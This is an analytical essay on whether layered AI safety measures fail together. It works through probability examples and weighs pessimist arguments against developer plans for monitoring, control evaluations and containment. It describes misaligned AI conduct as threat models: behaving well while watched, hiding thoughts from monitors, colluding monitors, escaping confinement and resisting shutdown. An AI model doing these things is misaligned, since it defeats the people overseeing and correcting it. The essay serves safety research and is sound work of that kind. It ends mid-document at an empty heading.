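# Do Pessimistic Arguments About AI Risk Overstate How Often Safety Measures Fail Together?

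## What does it mean for safeguards to fail together?

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI won't be misaligned, so companies that develop advanced AI plan to use several imperfect safety measures at once, so that harm would occur only if all of them failed. Some people who think the danger is very high argue that a capable misaligned AI would defeat all the measures together, in which case having many would protect little better than having one. This disagreement is partly about AI and partly about probability.

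A safeguard, or layer, is any measure that people take to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. The main kinds are these:

- Training methods shape how a model tends to behave. In one common method, people rate a model's answers and the training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- Tests put a model into contrived situations, usually before release, to look for dangerous abilities or bad conduct.
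- Monitors check what a running model reads, writes or does, and raise an alarm or block the action. Often the monitor is itself an AI model.
- Access limits keep a model away from things it could misuse, such as passwords, money or the open internet.
- Shutdown procedures let people stop a system that has begun to misbehave.

Alignment measures, of which training is the main example, aim to make an AI not want to cause harm. Control measures, such as monitors, access limits and shutdown procedures, restrict the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned. Tests serve both purposes, since a developer who sees a bad result can retrain the model or confine it more tightly.

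Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. The idea is much older than AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists similar approaches in chemical plants, biosecurity and nuclear weapons design. In AI it has become close to official advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, suggests several "independent and overlapping" layers, so that others still work when one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a defence against misuse of its models. How much protection the extra layers add depends largely on how independent they are.

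### The Swiss cheese picture

The best-known image of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), whose article on medical accidents, *Human error*, compared each defensive layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The layers include engineered defences (such as alarms and automatic shutdowns), people (such as surgeons, pilots and control room operators) and procedures. Every slice has holes, which continually open, shut and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment, letting the hazard through.

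Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and they can lie dormant for years. They include problems such as understaffing, untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures. A single latent condition can open holes in several slices, and so can a single group of people. In Reason's example, the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another before the explosion, so the same crew made holes in several slices.

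One event can weaken several safeguards at once, though many readers take the Swiss cheese model to be about chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a 2005 paper on the metaphor, describes holes that open and close at random and an accident when they happen to align. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, casts doubt on this reading with the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Three checks are meant to prevent it. Staff label the X-rays, the surgeon marks the site on first meeting the patient, and the team compares the mark with the medical record in the operating room. An emergency can weaken all three checks, because a hurried technologist mislabels the X-ray, the surgeon first meets the patient on the operating table, and nobody can ask an unconscious patient which leg hurts.

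Safeguards fail together when all of them fail on the same occasion. Engineers call this common-mode failure when it has a single shared cause. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) judges that gaps in health care safeguards line up distressingly often, well beyond what chance would produce. Joint failure would be even less a matter of chance if an opponent deliberately searched for gaps.

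Most industries find the holes in their safeguards by having accidents. During tests at the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov (2026) recounts in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that the flow of helium far exceeded the worst case considered credible in an earlier risk analysis. The laboratory survived the accident, so it could revise its scenario and change its protections. Reason likewise held that without close study of mishaps and near misses, an organisation cannot know the limits of safe operation until it has crossed them.

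A misaligned AI that got past every safeguard might also be able to keep people from correcting it, leaving them no second attempt. Joint failure therefore matters much more here than in most of engineering. A single safeguard can fail many times without disaster as long as another one holds, so developers can hope to learn how often each one fails. But they cannot wait for joint failures to learn how often those happen, so they have to infer that rate from the separate rates and some assumption about how the failures are related.

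### Three safeguards at 40%

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends using layers of safeguards, but nobody estimates how much a layer adds. A small example shows what that depends on.

Suppose a new AI system has three safeguards: its training, a monitor on its actions, and a limit on its access to outside systems. Any one of them, if it works, is enough to prevent a particular harm, and each has a 40% chance of failing. That 40% is the individual failure probability, the chance that a given safeguard fails, whether or not the others also fail. The figures come from the online discussion of *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). A commenter there used them to argue for research on measures such as confinement, whose failures seemed unlikely to coincide with a failure to teach an AI human values.

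If the safeguards are independent, the access limit has a 40% chance of failing whether or not the monitor has failed. The chance that all three safeguards fail together is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If they are perfectly dependent, they always fail together, and the chance of joint failure is 40%.

Both results follow from one rule. The probability that all three safeguards fail is the chance that the training fails, times the chance that the monitor fails given that the training has failed, times the chance that the access limit fails given that both have failed. These factors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 if the safeguards are independent, and 0.4, 1 and 1 if they are perfectly dependent. If they were, say, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, the probability would be about 17%. This is partial independence, in which safeguards fail together more often than independent ones would, but not every time one of them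 fails.

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument shows how those later factors can rise. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit system and people who review the design before anyone builds it. If the AI has learned a detailed model of what people approve of, the reviewers' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the AI may have fitted the design to win their approval. They compare it to a pupil who studies past examination papers instead of the subject. The examination may be as hard as ever, but it is no longer an independent check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI models to write, defend and test software, calls independence "the resource that defence in depth spends".

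Sakharov restricts multiplying failure probabilities to barriers that must all fail for one specific sequence of events to reach one specific outcome. A monitor that reads a model's answers to customers does nothing about files that the model copies through some other channel, so it shouldn't be counted as a barrier to that harm.

Dependence between safeguards raises the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when the safeguards are more reliable or more numerous. In the running example, full dependence makes joint failure about six times as likely. Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten, a billion times higher, if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be a tenth as likely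 to fail as the whole stack.

### The limit on how bad dependence can be

However the failures are related, the chance that all the safeguards fail together cannot be higher than the chance that the strongest one fails, because whenever they all fail, the strongest one has failed too. If three safeguards fail 60%, 40% and 10% of the time, all three fail together 2.4% of the time if their failures are independent, and 10% of the time in the worst possible case of dependence.

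So perfect dependence reduces protection to that of the best safeguard. In the running example, the system still avoids harm 60% of the time, but the other two layers contribute nothing. Someone who says that extra layers add no protection may be describing full dependence correctly, but to claim that the system has no protection at all, they must also assume that even the best layer is bad.

The limit is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If a monitor misses 40% of harmful acts in tests but would miss 90% of those by a more capable model, the calculation for that model should use 90%. The limit also treats the strength of each layer as fixed, but a team that trusts its monitor may test less thoroughly.

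Safeguards can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, when one tends to work where another doesn't. Three layers that each fail 40% of the time could in principle never all fail at once. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes using layers such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), anomaly detection and information security, in the hope that the strengths of one will make up for the weaknesses of another. Taken literally, this is a hope that the layers will fail together less often than independent ones would.

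### One cause that defeats everything

A simple model describes the cases between the extremes. With probability *q*, a shared cause defeats every safeguard. Otherwise, the safeguards fail independently. For two safeguards, Sakharov writes the chance of joint failure as *q* + (1 − *q*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂, where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are each safeguard's chance of failing when the shared cause is absent. The shared cause might be a fault in a sensor, power supply, piece of software or maintenance routine that both safeguards rely on.

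With three equal layers, the chance of joint failure is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*³, where *r* is the chance that a layer fails for reasons of its own. If *q* rises to 10% while *r* stays at 40%, each layer fails 46% of the time, because the shared cause adds to the layer's own failures. The layers are then weaker as well as more correlated, and the result mixes the two effects. To isolate the effect of correlation, *r* must fall so that each layer still fails 40% of the time overall. When *q* is 10%, that makes *r* one third, and the chance of joint failure is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.037, or about 13%.

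| Chance of the shared cause (*q*) | Chance that a layer fails without it (*r*) | Joint failure | Correlation between any two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 6.4% | 0 |
| 10% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 25% | 21.3% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 1 |

The last column gives the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for no correlation and 1 for perfect correlation. A correlation of only 0.17 doubles the chance of joint failure. Even then, the three layers together are three times as safe as one alone.

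Extra layers reduce only the part of the risk that comes from separate failures. With *q* at 10%, going from three layers to ten lowers the chance of joint failure from 13.3% to just over 10%, and adding more layers can't lower it below 10%. Ten independent layers of the same quality would fail together about once in ten thousand times. Strong systems are the most sensitive to shared causes. If Dung and Mai's ten safeguards had a shared cause of failure with a probability of just 1%, and each still failed 10% of the time, the chance of joint failure would rise from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. A developer would then gain far more from finding and removing the shared cause than from adding an eleventh safeguard.

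The model is crude because a real shared cause may defeat two safeguards but not the third, or may only make each somewhat more likely to fail. The value of *q* also can't be calculated from the model, and engineers in other fields have had to estimate it from experience.

### Weak layers and correlated layers

If each of the three safeguards fails 99% of the time, correlation can barely change the chance that all three fail together. That chance is 97% if they are independent and 99% if they are perfectly dependent. No other pattern of dependence can take it outside that range, because each safeguard works only 1% of the time, and even if their successes never overlap, at least one works only 3% of the time.

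The sentence "all the safeguards will fail" can express two different beliefs. One is that each safeguard is fairly reliable on its own, but a shared cause will defeat them all at once. The other is that each safeguard, even on its own, is almost certain to fail against the AI in question. Only the first belief is about correlation. To tell them apart, we need to estimate how likely a given safeguard is to fail and how much its failure raises the chance that the next one fails.

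The remedies also differ. If the problem is that safeguards tend to fail together, a developer should look for ones that work in different ways and share no weak point. If the problem is that each safeguard is weak, variety is nearly useless. It would take 274 fully independent safeguards, each with a 99% failure rate, to bring the chance that all of them fail down to the 6.4% in the running example. Better safeguards or a less capable AI would help. Evidence that safeguards fail independently doesn't refute the pessimist who thinks each one is almost worthless, and it shouldn't be much reassurance either.

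The two beliefs can also be the same belief held with different confidence. Suppose an observer gives a 40% chance that a future AI will be strong enough to beat any one safeguard 99% of the time, and a 60% chance that it will be weak enough to beat any one safeguard only 1% of the time. In either case, the safeguards fail independently. But because the observer doesn't know how strong the AI will be, they must put the chance of each safeguard failing at about 40% and the chance of all three failing at about 39%, which is almost perfect dependence. The AI's strength acts as the shared cause. A pessimist who is certain the AI will be strong would describe the same safeguards as independent and weak.

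## Do pessimists really say that every safeguard fails at once?

Critics often say that the most pessimistic writers on AI treat safety as all or nothing. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argues against the assumption that alignment has a single solution, and that humanity is doomed until it finds that solution and safe afterward. It recommends combining many independent methods, as bridge builders do with safety margins and redundant supports. Dung and Mai similarly contrast layered safety with a "unitary model", the search for one extremely dependable technique.

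The pessimists' own texts are less uniform than that. They contain at least four claims about why a stack of safeguards would not be enough:

- One cause, or one plan by the AI, defeats every safeguard. This is perfect correlation.
- Each safeguard is almost certain to fail against a far superior mind, whatever the other safeguards do.
- The people who design safeguards understand too little for any of their plans to work.
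- Layers add some protection, but too little to justify building the system.

All four arguments are reasons not to trust the stack of safeguards, so they are easy to confuse, and the same writer often makes several of them. Most of the texts are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who later led it.

### An argument from 2013

The Singularity Institute (SI), now called MIRI, planned to work out a theory of safe AI before building an AI. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author objected that teams with cruder methods would probably build advanced AI first, so somebody should also work on imperfect safety measures. They preferred a 40% chance of partial safety to a 10% chance of complete safety.

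Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had no chance. This objection concerns each idea's own chance of working. In his other point, he treated independence as the danger. Although independence helps when one working safeguard is enough, it hurts when every step in a long series has to go right. For example, if an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption is about 63%.

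Another commenter defended layered safeguards as a backup in case a proof of safety turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He allowed that tripwires (automatic checks that halt the AI when it does something suspicious) could reveal an unsafe design early enough for its builders to abandon it, but he called it suicidal to correct the AI after each alarm and carry on. He also thought it stupid for people to try to keep a superhuman AI confined by matching wits with it through a text channel.

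A sceptic went further, arguing that a superhuman AI could predict the tripwires or trick people into revealing them, so anyone who relied on them might as well not bother with confinement. The defender of layers answered that this follows only if failures are perfectly correlated or if extra layers weaken the others, and that otherwise an AI is less likely to beat two layers than one. The sceptic agreed, but called perfect correlation "a virtual certainty", because the AI would find a single point of failure nobody had thought of. The defender replied that this assumed the AI had magical powers, and left the discussion.

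That is one of the clearest statements of perfect correlation in the debate, and Yudkowsky didn't make it. The sceptic also gave no example of such a point of failure. The defender overlooked that a second layer adds nothing if the AI would beat it every time, even if its failures are unrelated to the first layer's.

A third commenter read Yudkowsky differently, as saying that no combination of defences could make a badly designed, self-improving AI safe enough to build, whereas a well-designed AI would be safe enough. The commenter agreed that several defences are safer than one, but thought this was beside Yudkowsky's point. This reading fits what Yudkowsky had just written about tripwires, which he considered useful but nowhere near sufficient.

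The stronger claim appeared again in 2025, in a reader's comment on *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack*, an article about Dung and Mai's work (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The reader thought it pointless to study whether failures are correlated, because an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures happen at the same time. The comment at least gives a mechanism, but an adversary that can make some safeguards fail together can't necessarily make all of them do so, and the comment doesn't argue that it could.

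### Seven keys and twenty codes

Yudkowsky's fullest discussion of layered safeguards is about computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) is a fictional dialogue in which a security expert, who largely speaks for him, describes a programmer protecting a file of passwords. The programmer encrypts the file, hides the key elsewhere on the disk, encrypts that key too, and continues until there are seven keys in seven places. An intruder who has obtained the first two keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other five the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own code, and a bug in that code may let an intruder in.

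This is a real argument for strong correlation, but it covers seven copies of one idea. The expert's remedy is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled form that the computer can use to check a login but that nobody can easily unscramble, so the file is of little use to a thief. The expert then adds a filesystem that keeps intruders away from the file, in case someone has secretly broken the hash, and an extra scrambling step for users who choose weak passwords. This is defence in depth, with each layer there in case an assumption behind another layer is wrong.

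The dialogue is harsher about weak layers. An amateur applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, confident that they can't all be breakable, and an intern at the US National Security Agency cracks them all in an afternoon. If each code independently had even a 10% chance of resisting the intern, there would be an 88% chance that at least one held. To break all twenty independent codes 95% of the time, the intern would need about a 99.7% chance of breaking each one. So either the codes are nearly worthless or they share a flaw. The story suggests both, since one person who doesn't understand cryptography invented all twenty.

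The expert in the dialogue advises having one main defence that is supposed to be unassailable, then adding others if they don't make the system harder to understand. The expert also calls shallow defences "often good ideas too". Someone who thought that all safeguards fail together would have no reason to say this.

### Barriers nobody should need

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment that Yudkowsky helped to create, applies the same thinking to AI. The principle is that people should design an advanced AI so that it and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it. If the AI isn't ready for the internet, they should try to design it so that it would do no harm online, and still keep it disconnected.

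The entry compares this to a nuclear power station. Engineers put a concrete shell around the reactor in case the core melts, but they don't run the reactor expecting the core to melt and the shell to contain it. Similarly, developers should keep an AI offline, and perhaps inside a cage that blocks radio signals, but design it as though those barriers did not exist. If the AI ever tried to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

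One reason for the principle is that an AI looking for a way out may consider routes its designers never imagined, so the designers can't be confident that they have blocked every one. Another is that a program's behavior results from what its designers built and ran, so a program that searches for ways to hurt them is a mistake even if the search finds nothing. The principle would therefore still apply if every barrier worked. It gives some safeguards priority over others, but designers should still build the lower-priority ones.

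It also has a gap, which the entry admits, because nobody knows how to make an AI want its off-switch. An AI that wants the switch to exist may still want nobody to press it, and one that will obey the switch may try to influence whether the operators press it. Without the main defence, a developer has only the fallbacks, and someone who follows the principle would say that having several of them isn't a good enough reason to go ahead.

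### Where *AGI Ruin* comes closest

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the pessimistic case, is a long numbered list of difficulties. Three passages do suggest joint failure.

The most direct statement of this claim is Yudkowsky's warning that a fast gain in capability may break many of the conditions for alignment at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of prehistory their behaviour roughly served that end. Then culture and technology, including contraception, developed very quickly compared with evolution, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour serving that end failed together. This is a single historical case that bears on what an AI wants, and it gives no reason to think that a password system or a power switch would fail at the same time.

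Another passage concerns AIs that check each other's work. If one AI designs a machine and a second reviews the design, the reviewer might agree to approve it in exchange for a share of the gains. The two layers of protection would then fail together. The argument applies to AIs capable enough to verify each other's commitments, or at least to recognise a hidden offer.

In the third passage, Yudkowsky writes that almost all the difficulty lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty, and that someone who managed this could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort. He seems to expect almost everything to fail until people understand the problem, and almost everything to work once they do. On this view, failures are strongly correlated because they share a cause, which is people's lack of understanding.

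Most of Yudkowsky's list is about the weaknesses of individual safeguards. People can't foresee the effects of plans made by something smarter than they are. An AI can behave well on purpose while people are watching. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Confinement works only on fairly weak AIs, because stronger ones could exploit their human operators. Each measure fails for its own reason, though most of the reasons depend on the AI's superior ability. Yudkowsky has little doubt that an AI will have that ability, so he is describing a set of safeguards that are each too weak.

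CeSIA's *ASI Safety*, a textbook chapter on superintelligence, makes this claim more briefly. It suggests that a superintelligent AI could escape our safeguards as easily as a person escapes constraints imagined by an ant. It also quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human. A child who played Stockfish on twenty boards would lose all twenty games because of the difference in skill, even if the boards had no flaw in common.

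### Six recipes for gold

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies' researchers can offer half a dozen plans for survival without any of them having a chance. If each plan independently had a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 74%. But Yudkowsky and Soares compare the plans to half a dozen from alchemists in the year 1100 for turning lead into gold, or six cures for rabies from doctors who believed in the four humours, none of which would have worked.

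Pessimists claim that the field doesn't yet know how to align a superintelligence, not that the task is impossible. Alchemists didn't know how to turn lead into gold, but modern physicists can do it in tiny amounts. Similarly, Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Taken literally, the alchemy analogy does describe failures with a shared cause. The alchemists all tried to change one element into another by chemical means, which can't be done, so a seventh recipe would have been as useless as the first six. Yudkowsky and Soares see a similar shared cause in AI. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* makes the same objection to Elon Musk's plan for a truth-seeking AI and Yann LeCun's plan for a submissive one: how developers train a young AI has little bearing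 on what it will pursue once it is far more capable. But the page also makes objections specific to each plan. Its objection to Musk's is that even an AI that valued truth above all would have better uses for resources than keeping people alive. Its objection to having AIs solve alignment is that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one or from a trap.

The comparison with alchemists is weaker as an argument about safeguards. Monitors and access limits already prevent some harm by existing AI systems, whereas alchemists never made any gold. Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that this partial success won't carry over to a much more capable AI, which the comparison can't do.

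### Multiplying in both directions

Soares has a separate argument that is easy to mistake for one about safeguards. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90% (posting as So8res, 2022). By "disjunctive" he meant that any one of many failures would be enough for disaster. He argued that to survive, humanity needs a workable strategy for using advanced AI, enough time to carry it out, researchers who spot every lethal problem in advance, and an organisation that can tell real solutions from fake ones, among many other things.

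When survival depends on meeting several requirements, correlation between them makes survival more likely. Suppose there are ten requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all ten is about 11% if they are independent and 80% if they are perfectly correlated. Soares agrees that the requirements are correlated through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's competence is low.

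His list also leaves out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. A commenter called titotal complained that Soares treated this as nearly certain without stating it. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human intelligence is far from any ceiling. For example, people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads in under a second. So the case for many routes to disaster assumes that barriers around a misaligned AI would fail. The reason given is the AI's superiority, and there is no argument that the barriers would fail together.

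Pessimists have a better argument against multiplying the failure rates of safeguards, based on what Yudkowsky named the multiple stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that the forecaster Nate Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance at each, for a total of at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at 75%.

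The page lists three errors behind such estimates. People multiply probabilities without assuming that the earlier stages have happened, and they forget that there may be ways around a stage. They also give middling probabilities to everything, so adding stages can make any outcome look unlikely. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky putting the failure to use conditional probabilities "first and foremost".

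An AI that must get past three safeguards is like Trump in Silver's forecast. Someone who multiplies 40% by 40% by 40% overlooks that an AI that has beaten its training and its monitor is probably unusually capable, or has unusually careless developers, and so is more likely to beat the access limit too. The AI might also find a route that avoids one of the safeguards. These are good reasons to reject full independence, but they don't establish full dependence. Silver should have raised the later probabilities above 50%, but not all to 100%.

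Arguments that list many routes to disaster have the opposite weakness. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 20%. An author who assigns each route 8%, which may still sound modest, gets a total of 80%.

### Which claims would partial independence refute?

As the 2013 sceptic and the 2025 reader put it, the claim is that one cause defeats every safeguard. Evidence that safeguards often fail separately would directly refute that. But both were describing an intelligent adversary that looks for a common weak point, so evidence from AI systems that are trying to beat their safeguards would count for much more than evidence from accidents or from systems that aren't trying to.

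To refute the claim that each safeguard is nearly worthless against a superior mind, someone would have to show that a particular safeguard has a reasonable chance of holding, however independent the safeguards are. It might not have to hold forever, though. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* notes that a layer that can't stop an attacker may still delay the attack, raise an alarm or use up the attacker's resources, much as an outpost does for the army behind it.

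Partial independence would also do little to answer the claim that the field is too immature. Alchemists would have failed to make gold even if each recipe had failed for a different reason. Partial independence might matter more to someone who isn't sure whether safety research is like alchemy, because measures that fail for different reasons are less likely to rest on a single mistake.

Whether layers add too little protection depends on how much risk is acceptable. In the running example, three independent safeguards still fail together 6.4% of the time, which many people would think far too high for an irreversible catastrophe. Yudkowsky, however, writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, provided it carried out a task big enough to stop others from building a worse one. If the safeguards in the running example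 were all that stood between such an AI and that outcome, the risk would be below his limit even if they were perfectly correlated, because the chance of joint failure would be 40%. His pessimism therefore can't come from correlation alone, and he must also believe that the best available safeguard would probably fail.

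## Do defenders of layered safety really assume independence?

The main advocates of layered safety rarely multiply each safeguard's modest chance of failing as though the layers were unrelated and conclude that the total risk is tiny. Pessimists who warn that one cause could defeat every safeguard often have that argument in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* asks for "independent" layers, but as advice on what to build. Dung and Mai multiply failure rates mainly to show how much the answer changes when failures are correlated. Beren Millidge comes closest to the argument in *The solution to alignment is many not one*, but disowns the calculation immediately after giving it.

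### Millidge's formula

Millidge imagines *N* safety techniques, all of which a misaligned AI must break to cause a catastrophe. For the case where they are independent, the essay gives this formula:

p(doom) = (1 − p(failure))^*N*

If p(failure) is the chance that a technique fails, as it appears to be, the formula is wrong. It gives the chance that every technique works. It would also make bad safeguards look better than good ones, since three that each fail 90% of the time would put the chance of doom at 0.1%, and three that each fail 10% of the time would put it at 73%. The correct formula is:

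p(doom) = p(failure)^*N*

This reverses those two results and gives 6.4% in the running example. Millidge may have written "failure" instead of "success", since (1 − p(success))^*N* is also correct. The slip doesn't affect the essay's argument that the risk shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

Millidge counts alignment methods among the *N* stacked techniques, along with constraint (limiting an AI's abilities, for instance by restricting its computing power) and containment (for instance, monitoring and automatic shutdown). But if an AI is misaligned, the alignment methods have already failed, so the probability of catastrophe is the probability that alignment fails times the probability that the other safeguards all fail against a misaligned AI. The second probability could be much higher than the failure rate of the same safeguards in ordinary use.

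Millidge acknowledges that the formula is too optimistic and calls independence perhaps its worst assumption. Millidge also grants that a powerful enough misaligned AI might break every technique at once, but gives two reasons to doubt that this would happen in practice: the AI wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced, and some safeguards weaken the AI, leaving it less able to attack the rest.

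The second reason is a good argument for stacking safeguards, but it also makes their failures more correlated. Suppose a constraint works 60% of the time. Containment fails 20% of the time against an AI that the constraint has weakened, and 70% of the time against one at full strength. Overall, containment fails 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7), as often as the constraint does. If the two failed independently, both would fail 16% of the time. Instead, both fail 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7), because containment does worst when the constraint has failed. Adding the constraint still cuts the risk of failure from 70% to 28%, despite the correlation, because containment alone would always face an AI at full strength.

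Someone can reject independence and still favour more layers, as Millidge does. Millidge claims only that the techniques are not completely correlated, and tells developers to ask how correlated each new measure is with the others. But the essay doesn't estimate the correlation, and its claim is consistent with a stack that fails 7% of the time or one that fails 39% of the time.

### Redundancy without numbers

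OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* doesn't discuss whether safeguards fail independently. OpenAI expects no single measure to make AI safe, so it borrows the layered approach of aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, which combines safeguards so that "all of them would need to fail" before an accident happens. This is true of any such stack, whether its layers are independent or perfectly correlated. OpenAI adds that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that stacking them lowers the odds of an attack or an alignment failure getting through. If the safeguards do differ in this way, their failures are probably not perfectly correlated, but OpenAI doesn't claim that they are independent.

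*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, expresses the hope that layers will compensate for one another's failures. This is likewise a reason for choosing varied layers rather than an estimate of how often they fail together.

OpenAI also says that it tests safeguards separately and end to end. In an end-to-end test, testers attack the whole stack and count how often an attack gets through, which measures joint failure without assuming anything about how the safeguards' failures are related. But testers can only try the attacks they think of, and they would need a great many trials to measure the failure rate of a stack that fails very rarely.

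The comparison with nuclear power and aerospace implies more rigor than OpenAI can yet deliver. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about how risky a system is, as an "aspirational north star". It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexities emerge at each level of AI capability. This caution is some evidence that OpenAI does not simply multiply its safeguards' failure rates and trust the result, which would assume that they fail independently.

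Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, also recommends defence in depth without discussing whether layers fail together. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* presents it as the alternative to waiting for one brilliant idea, perhaps from an AI scientist. The argument is mostly that safeguards take time to build and replace. For example, better ways to find software flaws would be of little use if nobody had built a system for sending secure updates to people's devices. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Barak therefore recommends that developers build safety into training, deployment and monitoring now, so that later discoveries can be put to use. That argument would hold even if the layers' failures were strongly correlated.

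Barak also doesn't believe that enough layers would contain every AI. If only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, he thinks humanity would be doomed. He hopes that many superintelligent AIs will exist and that the aligned ones will command more resources than the misaligned ones. This requires a kind of independence between AIs rather than between safeguards. If similar training gave most of the AIs the same hidden flaw, the ones expected to defend humanity might be misaligned too.

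### Assuming that the first line has failed

Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), deals with dependence more directly. It describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first tries to train an AI that doesn't pursue bad goals. The second uses monitoring and computer security to limit the damage if that training fails, treating the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy.

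To test the second line of defense, they propose control evaluations, in which a red team instructs or retrains a model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for real harm. The developer uses the model's success rate to estimate the chance that the safeguards fail given that alignment has failed, which is the probability required for the calculation. This estimate could be too low if a model that people made misbehave is easier to catch than one that became misaligned on its own.

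Shah and colleagues also take several precautions against shared failures:

- They suggest separating the red team that tests protections against misuse from the people who build them, to reduce "shared blind spots".
- They warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.
- They require that any argument from monitoring allow for collusion, in which an AI monitor is itself misaligned and chooses not to report another AI's bad actions.

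People who assumed independence would not need any of these. Even so, the two lines of defence share a component called amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, for instance by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. Shah and colleagues want to use it both to train the model and to strengthen the monitors that review the most suspicious cases. If it had a blind spot, the same bad behaviour could survive training and then get past the monitor.

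Their plan is also narrower than the one many pessimists attack. It covers AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, but it leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. It also assumes that capabilities won't jump suddenly, so developers can find mistakes as models improve. Someone who argues that a superintelligence would beat both lines of defence may be right without contradicting Shah and colleagues.

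OpenAI addressed shared weaknesses more explicitly in 2026. After a July security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) alone to contain highly capable models. It now relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their containment. Like a control evaluation, this tests the barriers against an AI that is working to defeat them.

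Some of the changes remove shared causes of failure. One is the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A service that many research environments use could give a model a way out of all of them. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Otherwise, training might teach the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would stop working. OpenAI is trying to keep one safeguard from breaking another, but we can't tell from these steps how much dependence remains.

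### Anthropic's shared premise

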